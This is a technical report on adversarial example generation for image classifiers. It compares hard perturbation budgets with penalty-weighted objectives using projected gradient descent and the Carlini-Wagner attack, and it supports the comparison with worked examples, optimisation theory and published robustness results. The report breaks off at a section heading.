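# Hard distance budgets and penalty terms in adversarial example generation: when each yields smaller perturbations

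## Two ways to keep a perturbation small

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, which mislabels a photograph it would otherwise label correctly because of a change too faint for most people to notice. Researchers call the change the perturbation and write it δ, so an input x becomes x + δ. A larger perturbation makes an error easier to cause but is also easier to see. One way to handle this conflict is to set a hard budget, which is a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, and search for the most damaging change within it. The other is to let the size vary and add a penalty for it to the objective, so that the search balances size against success.

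### Scores, gradients and norms

A classifier turns its input, which for an image is a long list of pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Below, f_k(x) is the score of class k and y is the correct class. An untargeted attack succeeds when any other class scores higher than y. A targeted attack is harder because it has to give one class, chosen beforehand, the highest score.

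Most of the methods rely on the gradient of a loss with respect to the input. Training a network already uses backpropagation to calculate how the loss responds to each weight. Carrying that calculation one stage further shows in which direction, and how strongly, a small change to each pixel would move the loss. This requires full knowledge of the network's structure and weights, known as white-box access. The assumption deliberately favors the attacker, and Biggio and Roli (2017) defend it in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, as the way to a worst-case evaluation.

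The size of δ is usually a norm. Take a perturbation of four pixel values, δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0):

- ℓ0 counts the changed values: 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes: 0.7.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change: 0.4.

Spreading the change evenly gives δ = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The ℓ2 norm is still 0.5, but ℓ0 rises to 4 and ℓ1 to 1.0, while ℓ∞ drops to 0.25. Which of the two perturbations is smaller therefore depends on the norm, and a result in one norm need not carry over to another. None of the norms matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

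### Three optimisation problems

The fixed-budget problem asks for the worst loss within a distance ε:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

L is a loss that grows as the model does worse on the correct class, and the last condition keeps every pixel value valid. The minimum-norm problem asks for the smallest change that causes an error:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f_k(x + δ) > f_y(x + δ) for some k ≠ y, and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

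The penalty problem drops the requirement of an error and puts a price on its absence:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ) subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

Here g is a misclassification loss. A common choice is the margin loss, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score, set to zero once the model misclassifies the input. A larger penalty weight c gives more priority to causing a misclassification and less to keeping the perturbation small.

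*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attack methods, sorts attacks into fixed-budget and minimum-norm families. The penalty problem is a common way to approach the minimum-norm problem, not a separate goal. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) explains why it is needed. The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε depends only on δ, so a search that leaves the budget can return to the nearest point inside it, an operation called projection. The condition that the model must err depends on the whole network, and no simple projection onto the set of misclassified inputs exists. Replacing that condition with a weighted term gives a problem that ordinary gradient descent can handle, but it requires choosing the weight c.

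### One step of each

Projected gradient descent is the standard method for the fixed-budget problem. In the ℓ∞ version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L)),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the current input, α is the step size and Π is the projection. The search computes the gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss, and then cuts back any entry of δ that exceeds ε in either direction. Clipping the pixels to the valid range finishes the step. (The word "descent" is a convention: the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

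Suppose a classifier has two inputs and two classes, and the correct class leads the other by 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2. At x = (0.6, 0.4) the lead is 1. The loss rises as the lead shrinks, so the signs of its gradient are (−1, +1) everywhere. With a step size of α = 0.1 and a budget of ε = 0.15, the first step gives δ = (−0.1, 0.1) and a lead of 0.3, so the classifier is still correct. The second step reaches (−0.2, 0.2), which is outside the budget, and projection returns it to (−0.15, 0.15), where the lead is −0.05 and the classifier errs. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that brings the lead to zero is 1/7, or about 0.143, so this budget is only slightly larger than necessary. With ε = 0.3, the same search would have continued to (−0.3, 0.3) and a lead of −1.1, because nothing in the fixed-budget objective rewards stopping early.

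A penalty search on the same classifier instead minimizes the squared Euclidean length of δ plus c times the margin loss. Suppose c = 0.6 and the step size is 0.1. The distance term has zero gradient at δ = 0, so the first step follows the margin loss alone to δ = (−0.24, 0.18), which has length 0.3 and a lead of −0.5. The classifier is now wrong and the margin loss is flat at zero, so only the distance term affects the next step. That step shrinks δ by a fifth, to length 0.24, and the classifier is still wrong. Another step shrinks δ to length 0.192, where the lead is positive again (0.04) and the margin loss is no longer zero. The search hovers around the true minimum of 0.2, and a sensible implementation keeps the smallest successful δ it has found. The search fails if c is too small. With c = 0.04, the gradients of the two terms cancel at length 0.1, halfway to the boundary, and the classifier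 never makes an error.

### Origins

Work on fooling classifiers is older than the term "adversarial example". Biggio and Roli trace it to studies of spam filters from 2004 onwards, which showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a message past a linear filter while leaving it readable. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers as well. They already used a hard budget, seeking the strongest possible evasion within a maximum amount of change.

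Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would turn one label into another. This is the targeted form of the minimum-norm problem. Because they judged it too hard to solve exactly, they minimised a penalty objective with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that can keep pixel values within their limits, and repeated the run with different penalty weights in a line search. On handwritten digits, the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers of 100 units fell to 0% under an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on the 0-to-1 scale). Under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%.

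Papers differ in which term the weight multiplies. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues minimised c|r| + loss, where r is the perturbation, so a larger c means a smaller and less reliable perturbation. This report uses the opposite convention, in which c multiplies the misclassification term, as in Carlini and Wagner's later attack. Dividing the 2013 objective by its weight converts it to the form used here, so their c corresponds to 1/c in this report. They describe a search for the minimum c that yields the target label, but because their c multiplies the distance, the largest successful c should give the smallest change.

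Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fixed ε to deep learning in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that because an 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, a classifier should not react to a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than that, which is a bound on its ℓ∞ norm. Yet in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, a perturbation with entries of size ε can shift the score by εmn, which can be large because images have many pixels. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of one simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%.

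One step takes little computation, which made adversarial training practical. This method trains a model on adversarial examples so that fooling it takes a larger perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the 89.4% error rate to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then stated the idea as a nested problem, in which an inner search solves the fixed-budget problem for each training image and an outer one adjusts the model's weights to minimise the resulting loss. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With the same budget for both attacks, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack and, with a better search, to 45.8% under twenty steps of projected gradient descent.

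### What "smaller" means

An attack produces one distance per image, and which of two attacks appears to give smaller perturbations can depend on how a paper summarises those distances, even if it reports them accurately. Suppose attack A fools a model on five images at distances 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0, and attack B does so at 0.42, 0.45, 0.48, 0.5 and 0.55. Attack A has the lower median (0.4 against 0.48), but attack B has the lower mean (0.48 against 0.56). The attack success rate at ε = 0.3, which is the share of images fooled within that distance, is 40% for A and zero for B. At ε = 0.6, it is 60% for A and 100% for B.

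The robustness curve holds all of this information. It plots, for every ε, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly:

ρ(ε) = share of images with d(x) > ε,

where d(x) is the smallest successful distance found for image x, and zero if the model was wrong to begin with. The success rate at ε is 1 − ρ(ε), the median is the point where the curve crosses one half, and the area beneath the curve is the mean distance. Biggio and Roli's version is the "security evaluation curve", and *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) defines the same object upside down, as error against ε. A minimum-norm attack supplies the whole curve from a single run per image, by counting the distances below each ε. For a fixed-budget attack, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) prescribes a binary search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. If both searches were perfect, the two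 routes would lead to the same curve. Real attacks can miss, so each measured distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum, and a better attack can move the curve down but never up.

Curves cross often enough to affect rankings. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compared four defensively trained CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ∞. The adversarially trained one had the lowest error at ε = 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). Those networks were small, but *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability among much stronger defences. Across a range of ℓ2 budgets, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Some of that movement may come from the ends of the range, where many models score nearly alike, and in ℓ∞ only one pair changed places beyond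 the customary ε. Both studies rank models, but the same arithmetic applies to ranking attacks.

The choice between the two problems depends on the purpose of the test. A tester with a stated threat level, say a change of at most 8/255 per pixel, wants the fixed-budget answer, because an attacker allowed that much change has no reason to use less. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, and recommend maximum-confidence attacks within a bound for security assessments. They reserve minimal perturbations for studying a model's sensitivity, meaning how far each input lies from an error. Projected gradient descent with a generous ε tends to end at the edge of its budget, as it did in the two-input example, so the size of its perturbation mostly reflects the chosen ε. A fair comparison of perturbation sizes with a penalty method therefore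 has to vary ε or shrink it during the search.

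## What optimisation theory predicts

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) treats finding the smallest perturbation as equivalent to solving the fixed-budget problem for every ε, so perfect searches of either kind would give the same robustness curve. A penalty objective has no such equivalence to either problem. Whether some weight c on the loss leads to the same perturbation depends on which loss is used.

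### A linear classifier worked by hand

In one two-class linear classifier, the correct class leads by 1 and the gradient of that lead has Euclidean length 4. The lead falls fastest when the perturbation points directly against the gradient, and after a distance t it is 1 − 4t. The smallest successful perturbation therefore has length 0.25, if a tie counts as an error. A fixed-budget search returns this length only when its budget ε is 0.25.

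With squared distance and the margin loss, the penalty objective is

t² + c · max(0, 1 − 4t).

As long as the classifier is correct, the slope of this objective is 2t − 4c, which is zero at t = 2c. With c = 0.1 the minimum lies at t = 0.2, where the correct class still leads by 0.2, and the attack fails. At c = 0.125 the minimum reaches the boundary, and a larger c does not push it any further. Beyond t = 0.25 the margin loss is flat at zero and only t² remains, which rises. So c = 0.125, c = 1 and c = 1,000 all have their exact minimum at 0.25. (If t replaces t², the threshold moves to c = 0.25, and below it the best choice is to leave the input alone.)

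Now replace the margin loss with the smooth function log(1 + exp(1 − 4t)). For two classes this is the cross-entropy loss measured towards the wrong class. It keeps shrinking as the mistake becomes more confident and never reaches zero, so there is always something to gain from a longer perturbation. The minimum satisfies

t = 2c / (1 + exp(4t − 1)).

At c = 0.25 the solution is exactly 0.25, the true minimum, but at c = 1 it is about 0.515, roughly twice as large. Squaring the margin loss makes the solution too small instead. It becomes t = 4c / (1 + 16c), which approaches 0.25 as c grows but stays below it for every finite c, so the perturbed input is never misclassified.

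| Weight c | Margin loss | Smooth loss | Squared margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 (fails) | 0.125 (fails) | 0.154 (fails) |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.200 (fails) |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.515 | 0.235 (fails) |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.989 | 0.248 (fails) |
| 100 | 0.250 | 1.475 | 0.2498 (fails) |

Each entry is the length t at which the objective is lowest. Whether an excessive weight makes the optimal perturbation longer than necessary depends on the shape of the loss. It does not with the margin loss, but with the smooth loss every weight above 0.25 does, although the overshoot grows far more slowly than the weight.

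### When a penalty is exact

Optimisation theorists call a penalty exact if some finite weight is enough, so that above it the penalty problem and the constrained problem have the same solutions. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, gives a condition that requires neither convexity nor differentiability. Let D be the distance, D* its smallest value among successful inputs, and g a loss that is zero on successful inputs and positive on all others. The least sufficient weight is then

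c* = sup (D* − D(x′)) / g(x′),

where x′ ranges over the valid inputs that do not succeed and sup is the least upper bound. Each ratio divides the distance an attacker would save by stopping at x′ by the loss still outstanding there. The penalty is exact if and only if c* is finite.

In the linear case with the margin loss, the ratio is (0.0625 − t²) / (1 − 4t), which simplifies to (0.25 + t) / 4 and rises to 0.125, the threshold found above, as t approaches the boundary. With the squared margin loss, the denominator approaches zero faster than the numerator, so the ratio grows without limit. Dolgopolik shows that this is the general rule for smooth penalty terms. A smooth loss that is zero on the successful inputs and positive elsewhere must be flat where the two regions meet, so an attacker just short of the boundary can reduce the distance with almost no increase in loss. The margin loss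 avoids this because it has a kink there. The smooth loss in the table does not meet the definition, since it is still positive after the model misclassifies the input.

### A budget that no weight can reproduce

Neural networks are not linear, and a weighted sum can then miss solutions. Suppose an attacker has just three candidate inputs, which differ in distance and misclassification loss:

- P: distance 0, loss 10 (the unchanged input)
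- Q: distance 1, loss 6
- R: distance 2, loss 0 (the only success)

A budget of 1 selects Q, the most damaging candidate within that distance. The weighted sums are 10c for P, 1 + 6c for Q and 2 for R. Q has a lower sum than P only if c is above 1/4, and a lower sum than R only if c is below 1/6, so no weight selects Q. P has the lowest sum when c is below 0.2, and R has the lowest when c is above 0.2.

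The reason is visible when the candidates are plotted with distance on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical. Minimising a weighted sum is equivalent to raising a sloping line from below until it touches a candidate, with c setting the slope. At distance 1, the line from P to R is at a loss of 5 and Q is at 6, so any rising line meets P or R before Q. If Q's loss were 4, every c between 1/6 and 1/4 would select it.

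The same problem occurs with a continuous range of candidates. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, analyses minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. The solution is x = arcsin ε, inside the interval, but every fixed weighted sum of cos x and sin x has its minimum at an end of the interval. In general, minimising a weighted sum reaches only those points of the trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, the curve formed by a string stretched underneath it.

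An input that minimises the weighted sum is still optimal for a budget equal to its own distance, because any input at the same distance or less with a lower loss would also have a lower sum. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, called this property "fail-safe". P is therefore optimal for a budget of 0, and R for a budget of 2. A letter in the same journal, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, objected that this property can be of little help. In simple problems with a non-convex objective, each weighted problem was easy to solve, but there was no visible way to combine the solutions into even a reasonable approximation of the one wanted. Likewise, a tester who sweeps c when attacking one image gets valid points on that image's curve of loss against budget, but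 may get none near the ε of interest.

The answer to the minimum-norm problem is R, the nearest success, and every c above 0.2 finds it. The formula for c* agrees: the ratios are 2/10 for P and 1/6 for Q, and the larger is 0.2. R has zero loss, the lowest the margin loss can go, so it lies at the end of the trade-off curve, where a weighted sum can reach it even if the curve has a dent. A weighted sum can thus miss the answer to a fixed-budget problem and still find the minimum-norm one. Ramirez and colleagues make the same distinction when they exempt from their criticism the classical penalties, which apply only when a constraint is violated. Such a penalty would also solve the fixed-budget problem. If an attacker minimises the loss plus a penalty on distance in excess of 1, then P totals 10, Q totals 6 and R totals the penalty itself, so any penalty above 6 per unit of excess distance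 selects Q.

### Multipliers and the duality gap

Lagrange multipliers connect these results. In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe form the Lagrangian of a problem by adding each constraint function to the objective, weighted by its own multiplier. For the linear classifier this gives t² + λ(1 − 4t), which uses the lead itself in place of the margin loss, so a negative lead lowers the Lagrangian. For a fixed λ, the minimum over all t is λ − 4λ², which is the dual function. It cannot exceed the true minimum of t², because every successful input has a lead of zero or less and therefore a Lagrangian no larger than its squared distance. This result, called weak duality, also holds for non-convex problems.

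A penalty search whose weight is too small to produce an adversarial example can still give a useful lower bound on the length of the shortest one. With c = 0.1 the search fails, but its objective value is the dual function at λ = 0.1, which is 0.06. No perturbation shorter than √0.06, or about 0.245, can therefore fool the classifier, and this bound is close to the length of the shortest perturbation that does. The bound is highest at λ = 0.125, where the dual function is 0.0625 and the bound is exactly 0.25.

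The duality gap is the difference between the true optimum and the best such bound, and it is zero in the linear case. Boyd and Vandenberghe explain that convex problems usually have no gap, and that a convex problem with inequality constraints has none if some point satisfies them all strictly (Slater's condition). Their treatment of norm minimisation also covers distances other than ℓ2. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation equals the lead divided by the dual norm of its gradient. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. The two-input classifier in the previous section had a lead of 1 and a gradient of (4, −3), so its smallest perturbation is 1/5 in ℓ2 and 1/7 in ℓ∞.

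The best multiplier also measures how quickly the smallest squared distance rises as the required lead becomes more negative. In the linear case, requiring a lead of −0.01 instead of zero raises that distance by about 0.00125, or 0.125 per unit of lead. The same number was the threshold for an exact penalty because, according to *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011), a penalty with a kink is exact once its weight exceeds the largest multiplier in absolute value. *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) repeats the rule and distinguishes between algorithms that assume a sufficient weight from the start and those that adjust it as they run.

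For the three candidates, the fixed-budget problem has a duality gap. The lowest loss within a distance of 1 is 6. With a multiplier λ on the excess distance, the Lagrangian is 10 − λ for P, 6 for Q and λ for R. The smallest of these values reaches its maximum of 5 at λ = 5, so the gap is 6 − 5 = 1, which is the vertical distance between Q and the line from P to R. In the minimum-norm problem, the smallest of 10c, 1 + 6c and 2 rises to 2 at c = 0.2 and stays there, and the gap is zero.

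Even the correct multiplier is not always usable. In the cosine problem of Ramirez and colleagues, it makes the Lagrangian flat at the constrained solution, but that point is a maximum of the Lagrangian, not a minimum. A search that descends on x while updating the multiplier then oscillates or ends up at an endpoint unless the updates are damped. A later section covers augmented Lagrangian attacks, which add this damping.

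### Does a matching weight always exist?

Carlini and Wagner replaced the constrained problem with a penalty because, they claimed, some c > 0 gives both problems the same solution. They gave no proof, and they applied the claim to any loss that is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds. The claim is false for a class that broad. Suppose there is a fourth candidate, S, at distance 2.1 with a raw lead of −20, which means the model is very confidently wrong. Under the smooth loss, P has a loss of about 10, R of 0.69 and S of nearly zero. R beats P only if c exceeds 0.215 and beats S only if c is below 0.144, so no value of c selects R, the nearest success. The harm is slight here because S is only 5% farther away than R.

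With a loss cut off at zero, c* may be infinite. Suppose the lead in the linear example were (1 − 4t)³. The model would still err from t = 0.25 onwards, but the lead would level out as it reached zero. Stopping at t = 0.225 would leave a lead of only 0.001 and shorten the perturbation by a tenth. In this case the ratio in the formula for c* has no upper limit, so with any finite weight the penalty method stops before t = 0.25 and the model still classifies the input correctly.

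Most of the networks Carlini and Wagner had in mind cannot behave like this because they consist of ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. This makes the raw class scores piecewise linear. Within each piece the lead approaches zero at a constant rate, and the number of pieces is finite, so the margin loss grows at least in proportion to the distance from the nearest successful input. Dolgopolik shows that such growth makes the penalty exact at each solution and, because pixel values are bounded, exact overall. The claim is therefore true for the loss Carlini and Wagner recommend, on the networks they attacked, as long as an adversarial example exists. The argument is simpler for stored images. An image with 256 levels per pixel has a finite number of possible versions, so c* is the largest of finitely many ratios. However, attacks work with continuous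 pixel values and round afterwards, and the largest ratio may be far too big for a search to use.

Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven losses on handwritten digits fits the theory fairly well. They chose c by 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of gradient descent, and drew the target class at random. When they clipped the pixels to the valid range after each step, the margin loss on raw scores gave a mean ℓ2 distance of 3.41 and its smooth counterpart 3.43, both with a success rate of 100%. This near tie is expected from the table above, because the smooth loss also has its minimum at the boundary once c is right. When they applied the margin loss to softmax probabilities instead of raw scores, it succeeded for only 74% of the images, with a mean of 15.06 among those. This worse result is due to the search rather than the location of the optimum.

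### Why a large weight still hurts

Gradient descent uses only the local slope, so a step can overshoot the optimum. In the linear example with the margin loss and c = 100, the slope just below the boundary is 0.5 − 400, or about −400. With a step size of 0.01, one step moves t by about 4, which is 16 times the length of the smallest perturbation. The margin loss is then zero, so only the distance term is active, and it shrinks t by 2% per step. The next table follows this search from t = 0 and lists the shortest successful perturbation so far.

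| Weight c | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

All three objectives have the same minimum, and with enough steps all three searches find it. With 100 steps, the largest weight returns a perturbation more than twice as long as necessary. Too small a weight also slows the search, which first succeeds at step 89 when c = 0.15. A smaller step size would reduce the jump at c = 100 but would make the return proportionally slower. Carlini and Wagner mostly used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a large c does not cause such a jump. It still affects the direction, because a heavily weighted loss far outweighs the distance term. Carlini and Wagner describe the early steps under a large c as "overly-greedy", meaning that they follow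 the steepest decrease in the loss and ignore the distance.

A loss can also force the search to use a much larger weight than the optimum requires, as happens with softmax probabilities. Far from the boundary, the target class has a probability close to zero that hardly responds to small changes, and descent can begin only if c times the slope of the loss exceeds the slope of the distance. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. They give these figures for cross-entropy, but the figures fit the bare probability better, since the logarithm in the usual cross-entropy cancels most of the flatness. For a margin loss that vanishes once the target's probability reaches one half, the average weight that worked was a million. If the probability follows a logistic curve from almost zero up to one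 half at distance t*, the theoretical threshold c* is only 2t* for unsquared distance, or about 7 for a typical digit. The search therefore needs a weight of a million to leave the starting point, but that weight is far too large from then on.

Ill-conditioning is a related problem, and the squared margin loss shows it most clearly. In the linear example, the curvature of that objective is 2 + 32c along the direction that lowers the lead and 2 in every other direction. Gradient descent becomes unstable if its step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, and a step that small makes slow progress where the curvature is low. At c = 1 the curvatures differ by a factor of 17, and any part of the perturbation that doesn't help lower the lead can halve in about six steps. At c = 100 they differ by a factor of 1,601, and halving takes about 550 steps. The higher weight is more accurate,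 however, because its optimum is within 0.1% of the boundary, compared with 6% short of it at c = 1. Rony and colleagues cite slow convergence and ill-conditioning as the standard complaints about penalty methods.

Up to this point, a large weight has only made the search slower. On a curved model, it can also leave the final perturbation larger than necessary, because gradient descent stops at local minima. Suppose the model errs for t between 0.25 and 0.3, is correct again after that, and errs from 0.6 onwards. With c = 0.15, the search moves slowly up to 0.25 and stays there. With c = 100, the first step jumps past both 0.3 and 0.6. The search then moves slowly back to 0.6 and stays near it, because the loss pushes it back out whenever it enters the region of correct answers, even though the penalty objective still has its global minimum at 0.25. To address this, Carlini and Wagner restart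 from several random points, no farther from the image than the best adversarial example found so far. Fixed-budget searches also get stuck in local optima, but projection keeps the perturbation no longer than ε even after a bad step.

### Short searches on deep networks

Every guarantee above concerns a global minimum, and a gradient search on a deep network does not guarantee one. The lower bounds from weak duality also require the lowest value of the Lagrangian over all inputs. A search may stop at a higher value, so a failed penalty attack proves nothing about the nearest adversarial example. Rony and colleagues warn that the alternative, solving the dual problem directly, may be intractable or unstable for non-convex problems.

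The threshold c* is also not known in advance, because its formula contains D*, the distance that the attack is meant to find. In the linear case with squared distance, c* is twice the smallest distance divided by the slope of the lead, so it differs from image to image. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 also divides c* by 1,000 without changing any prediction. Rony and colleagues cite evidence that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude across images and models. A budget does not depend on the scale of the scores, because ε is itself a distance. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights, with the positive ones spanning six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54%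 or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. They concede that a finer grid might well have contained a suitable weight.

None of this shows that the constrained search does better within a fixed number of steps. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that in practice adding a penalty is much more robust than satisfying a constraint exactly, and that in non-convex problems the exact approach loses many of its attractive properties, such as optimality. The length of the perturbation after 100 steps depends on the step size, the starting point and the curvature of the network, none of which the theorems on exactness and duality determine.

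## What happens when the penalty weight is varied

In theory, with the margin loss, the same smallest perturbation is optimal for every weight above some threshold, so any excess length must come from the search. Much of the evidence on real networks comes from an attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016, which solves the penalty problem several times for each image, with a different weight c each time.

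### The Carlini-Wagner attack

In its ℓ2 form the attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(max_{k≠t} f_k(x′) − f_t(x′), −κ),

where x′ is the perturbed image and t is the target class. The inner difference is the lead of the strongest other class over the target. With κ = 0 this is the targeted version of the margin loss. A positive κ, called the confidence, keeps rewarding the search until the target leads by κ. The perturbation grows as a result, but it is more likely to fool a second model too. When Carlini and Wagner trained two digit networks, each on half of the training data, nearly all the adversarial examples made for one network at κ = 20 also fooled the other. They set κ to 0 for their distance measurements.

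The search must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping the pixels after each step upsets optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because the clipped pixel is no longer where the optimiser left it. Clipping inside the objective causes a different problem: a pixel that has gone too far has a zero gradient, so the search cannot tell that it should come back. The attack avoids both by writing each pixel as

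x′ = ½ (tanh w + 1)

and searching over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any value of w gives a valid pixel.

Pixels near black or white change slowly when the search adjusts w. Pure black corresponds to w = −∞, so implementations first shrink the pixel range by a factor of 0.999999, which puts a black pixel at about w = −7.25. Raising its brightness to 0.1 requires moving w to about −1.10, which takes hundreds of steps at a typical step size of 0.01. Handwritten digits have mostly black backgrounds, so a short search with small steps is at a particular disadvantage on them.

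Carlini and Wagner tried minimizing the objective with plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found perturbations of the same quality, but Adam was the fastest. It came within 5% of its optimum in 1,000 steps for 92% of the attacks, though they ran it for 10,000 to be safe.

An outer loop then looks for the smallest c that succeeds. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the technical report of a software library from IBM, write out a slightly simplified version of the rule. After each failure c doubles, until the first success. From then on the search repeatedly halves the interval between the largest weight that failed and the smallest that worked. In the linear classifier of the previous section, where the threshold was 0.125, a start at 0.01 gives this sequence:

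0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.12, 0.14, 0.13, 0.125.

The fifth weight, c = 0.16, is the first to succeed. If the inner search were perfect, the last four weights would not improve the result, because the optimum at c = 0.16 already lies on the boundary. They help in practice because gradient descent ends at a slightly different distance for each weight, and the attack keeps the shortest successful perturbation overall.

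Where the final rounding to 256 levels spoils the result, a greedy search can repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

### Losses that make the weight hard to set

Carlini and Wagner also ran their comparison of seven losses with the tanh substitution. The table gives results for 1,000 random instances on handwritten digits, first for a random target class and then for each image's hardest target. Distances are ℓ2 means over successful attacks only.

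| Loss | Random target: success | Mean distance | Hardest target: success | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| Margin, probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| Smooth margin, probabilities | 44% | 3.47 | 17% | 3.09 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from ½ | 55% | 4.03 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 |
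| Margin, raw scores | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| Smooth margin, raw scores | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 |

The margin loss on probabilities has the lowest mean in each half of the table, but it failed on most images. Its mean covers only the images that were easy enough for it, so the mean is a poor measure of how well the loss works. Among the four losses that always succeeded, the margin loss on raw scores gave the smallest perturbations, about 20% smaller than those from cross-entropy.

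Losses computed directly on probabilities have the flat start described in the previous section, so a weight large enough to get the search moving is far too large later on. Losses computed on raw scores avoid this problem because the target's raw score rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example (the correlation was above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images). One weight can therefore work for the whole descent.

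Carlini and Wagner's table shows that losses on bare probabilities did badly in all three forms. That is a safer conclusion than their own, that cross-entropy performs worst. Their fifth loss is printed as −log(2p − 2), which has no real value for any probability p. If they meant −log(2p), it differs from the usual cross-entropy only by a constant, yet it did almost as well as the margin loss.

### The sweep and the histogram

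To see the effect of c alone, Carlini and Wagner ran the margin loss on handwritten digits with values of c from 0.01 to 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, so the useful range was about 0.1 to 1. Above 1 the perturbations grew, as expected, because gradient descent overshoots when the weight is large.

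The sweep usually supports choosing the smallest penalty weight c that produces a successful attack. This choice gave a distance within 5% of the best weight's result for 70% of the attacks, and within 30% for 98% of them. In the other 30% of attacks, a larger weight gave a noticeably shorter perturbation. This can happen on a nonlinear model, where a slightly larger weight may move the search to a nearer part of the decision boundary.

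The best penalty weight, c, varies widely from one image to the next, which an average over many digits does not show. Rony and colleagues plotted a histogram of the best c for each image, found with nine search steps on the same kind of data. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), a ratio of more than 65,000. They were often higher for adversarially trained models than for ordinary ones.

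The linear case suggests why. With a lead of m and a slope of s, the smallest perturbation is m/s and the threshold weight is 2m/s². Adversarial training lowers s by making the scores respond less to small changes. Halving s doubles the smallest perturbation but quadruples the weight needed to find it.

Defensive distillation shifts the suitable weight in the other direction. This defence trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It divides the raw scores by a "temperature" during training, but not when the network is in use. In Carlini and Wagner's version, at temperature 100, the average size of the raw scores (their ℓ1 norm) rose from 5.8 to 482. If the slopes grow in the same proportion, a weight that suited the ordinary network is about 80 times too large for the distilled one. The search over c compensates for such differences. When Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature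 from 1 to 100, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the distance their attack found.

### One weight for a whole dataset

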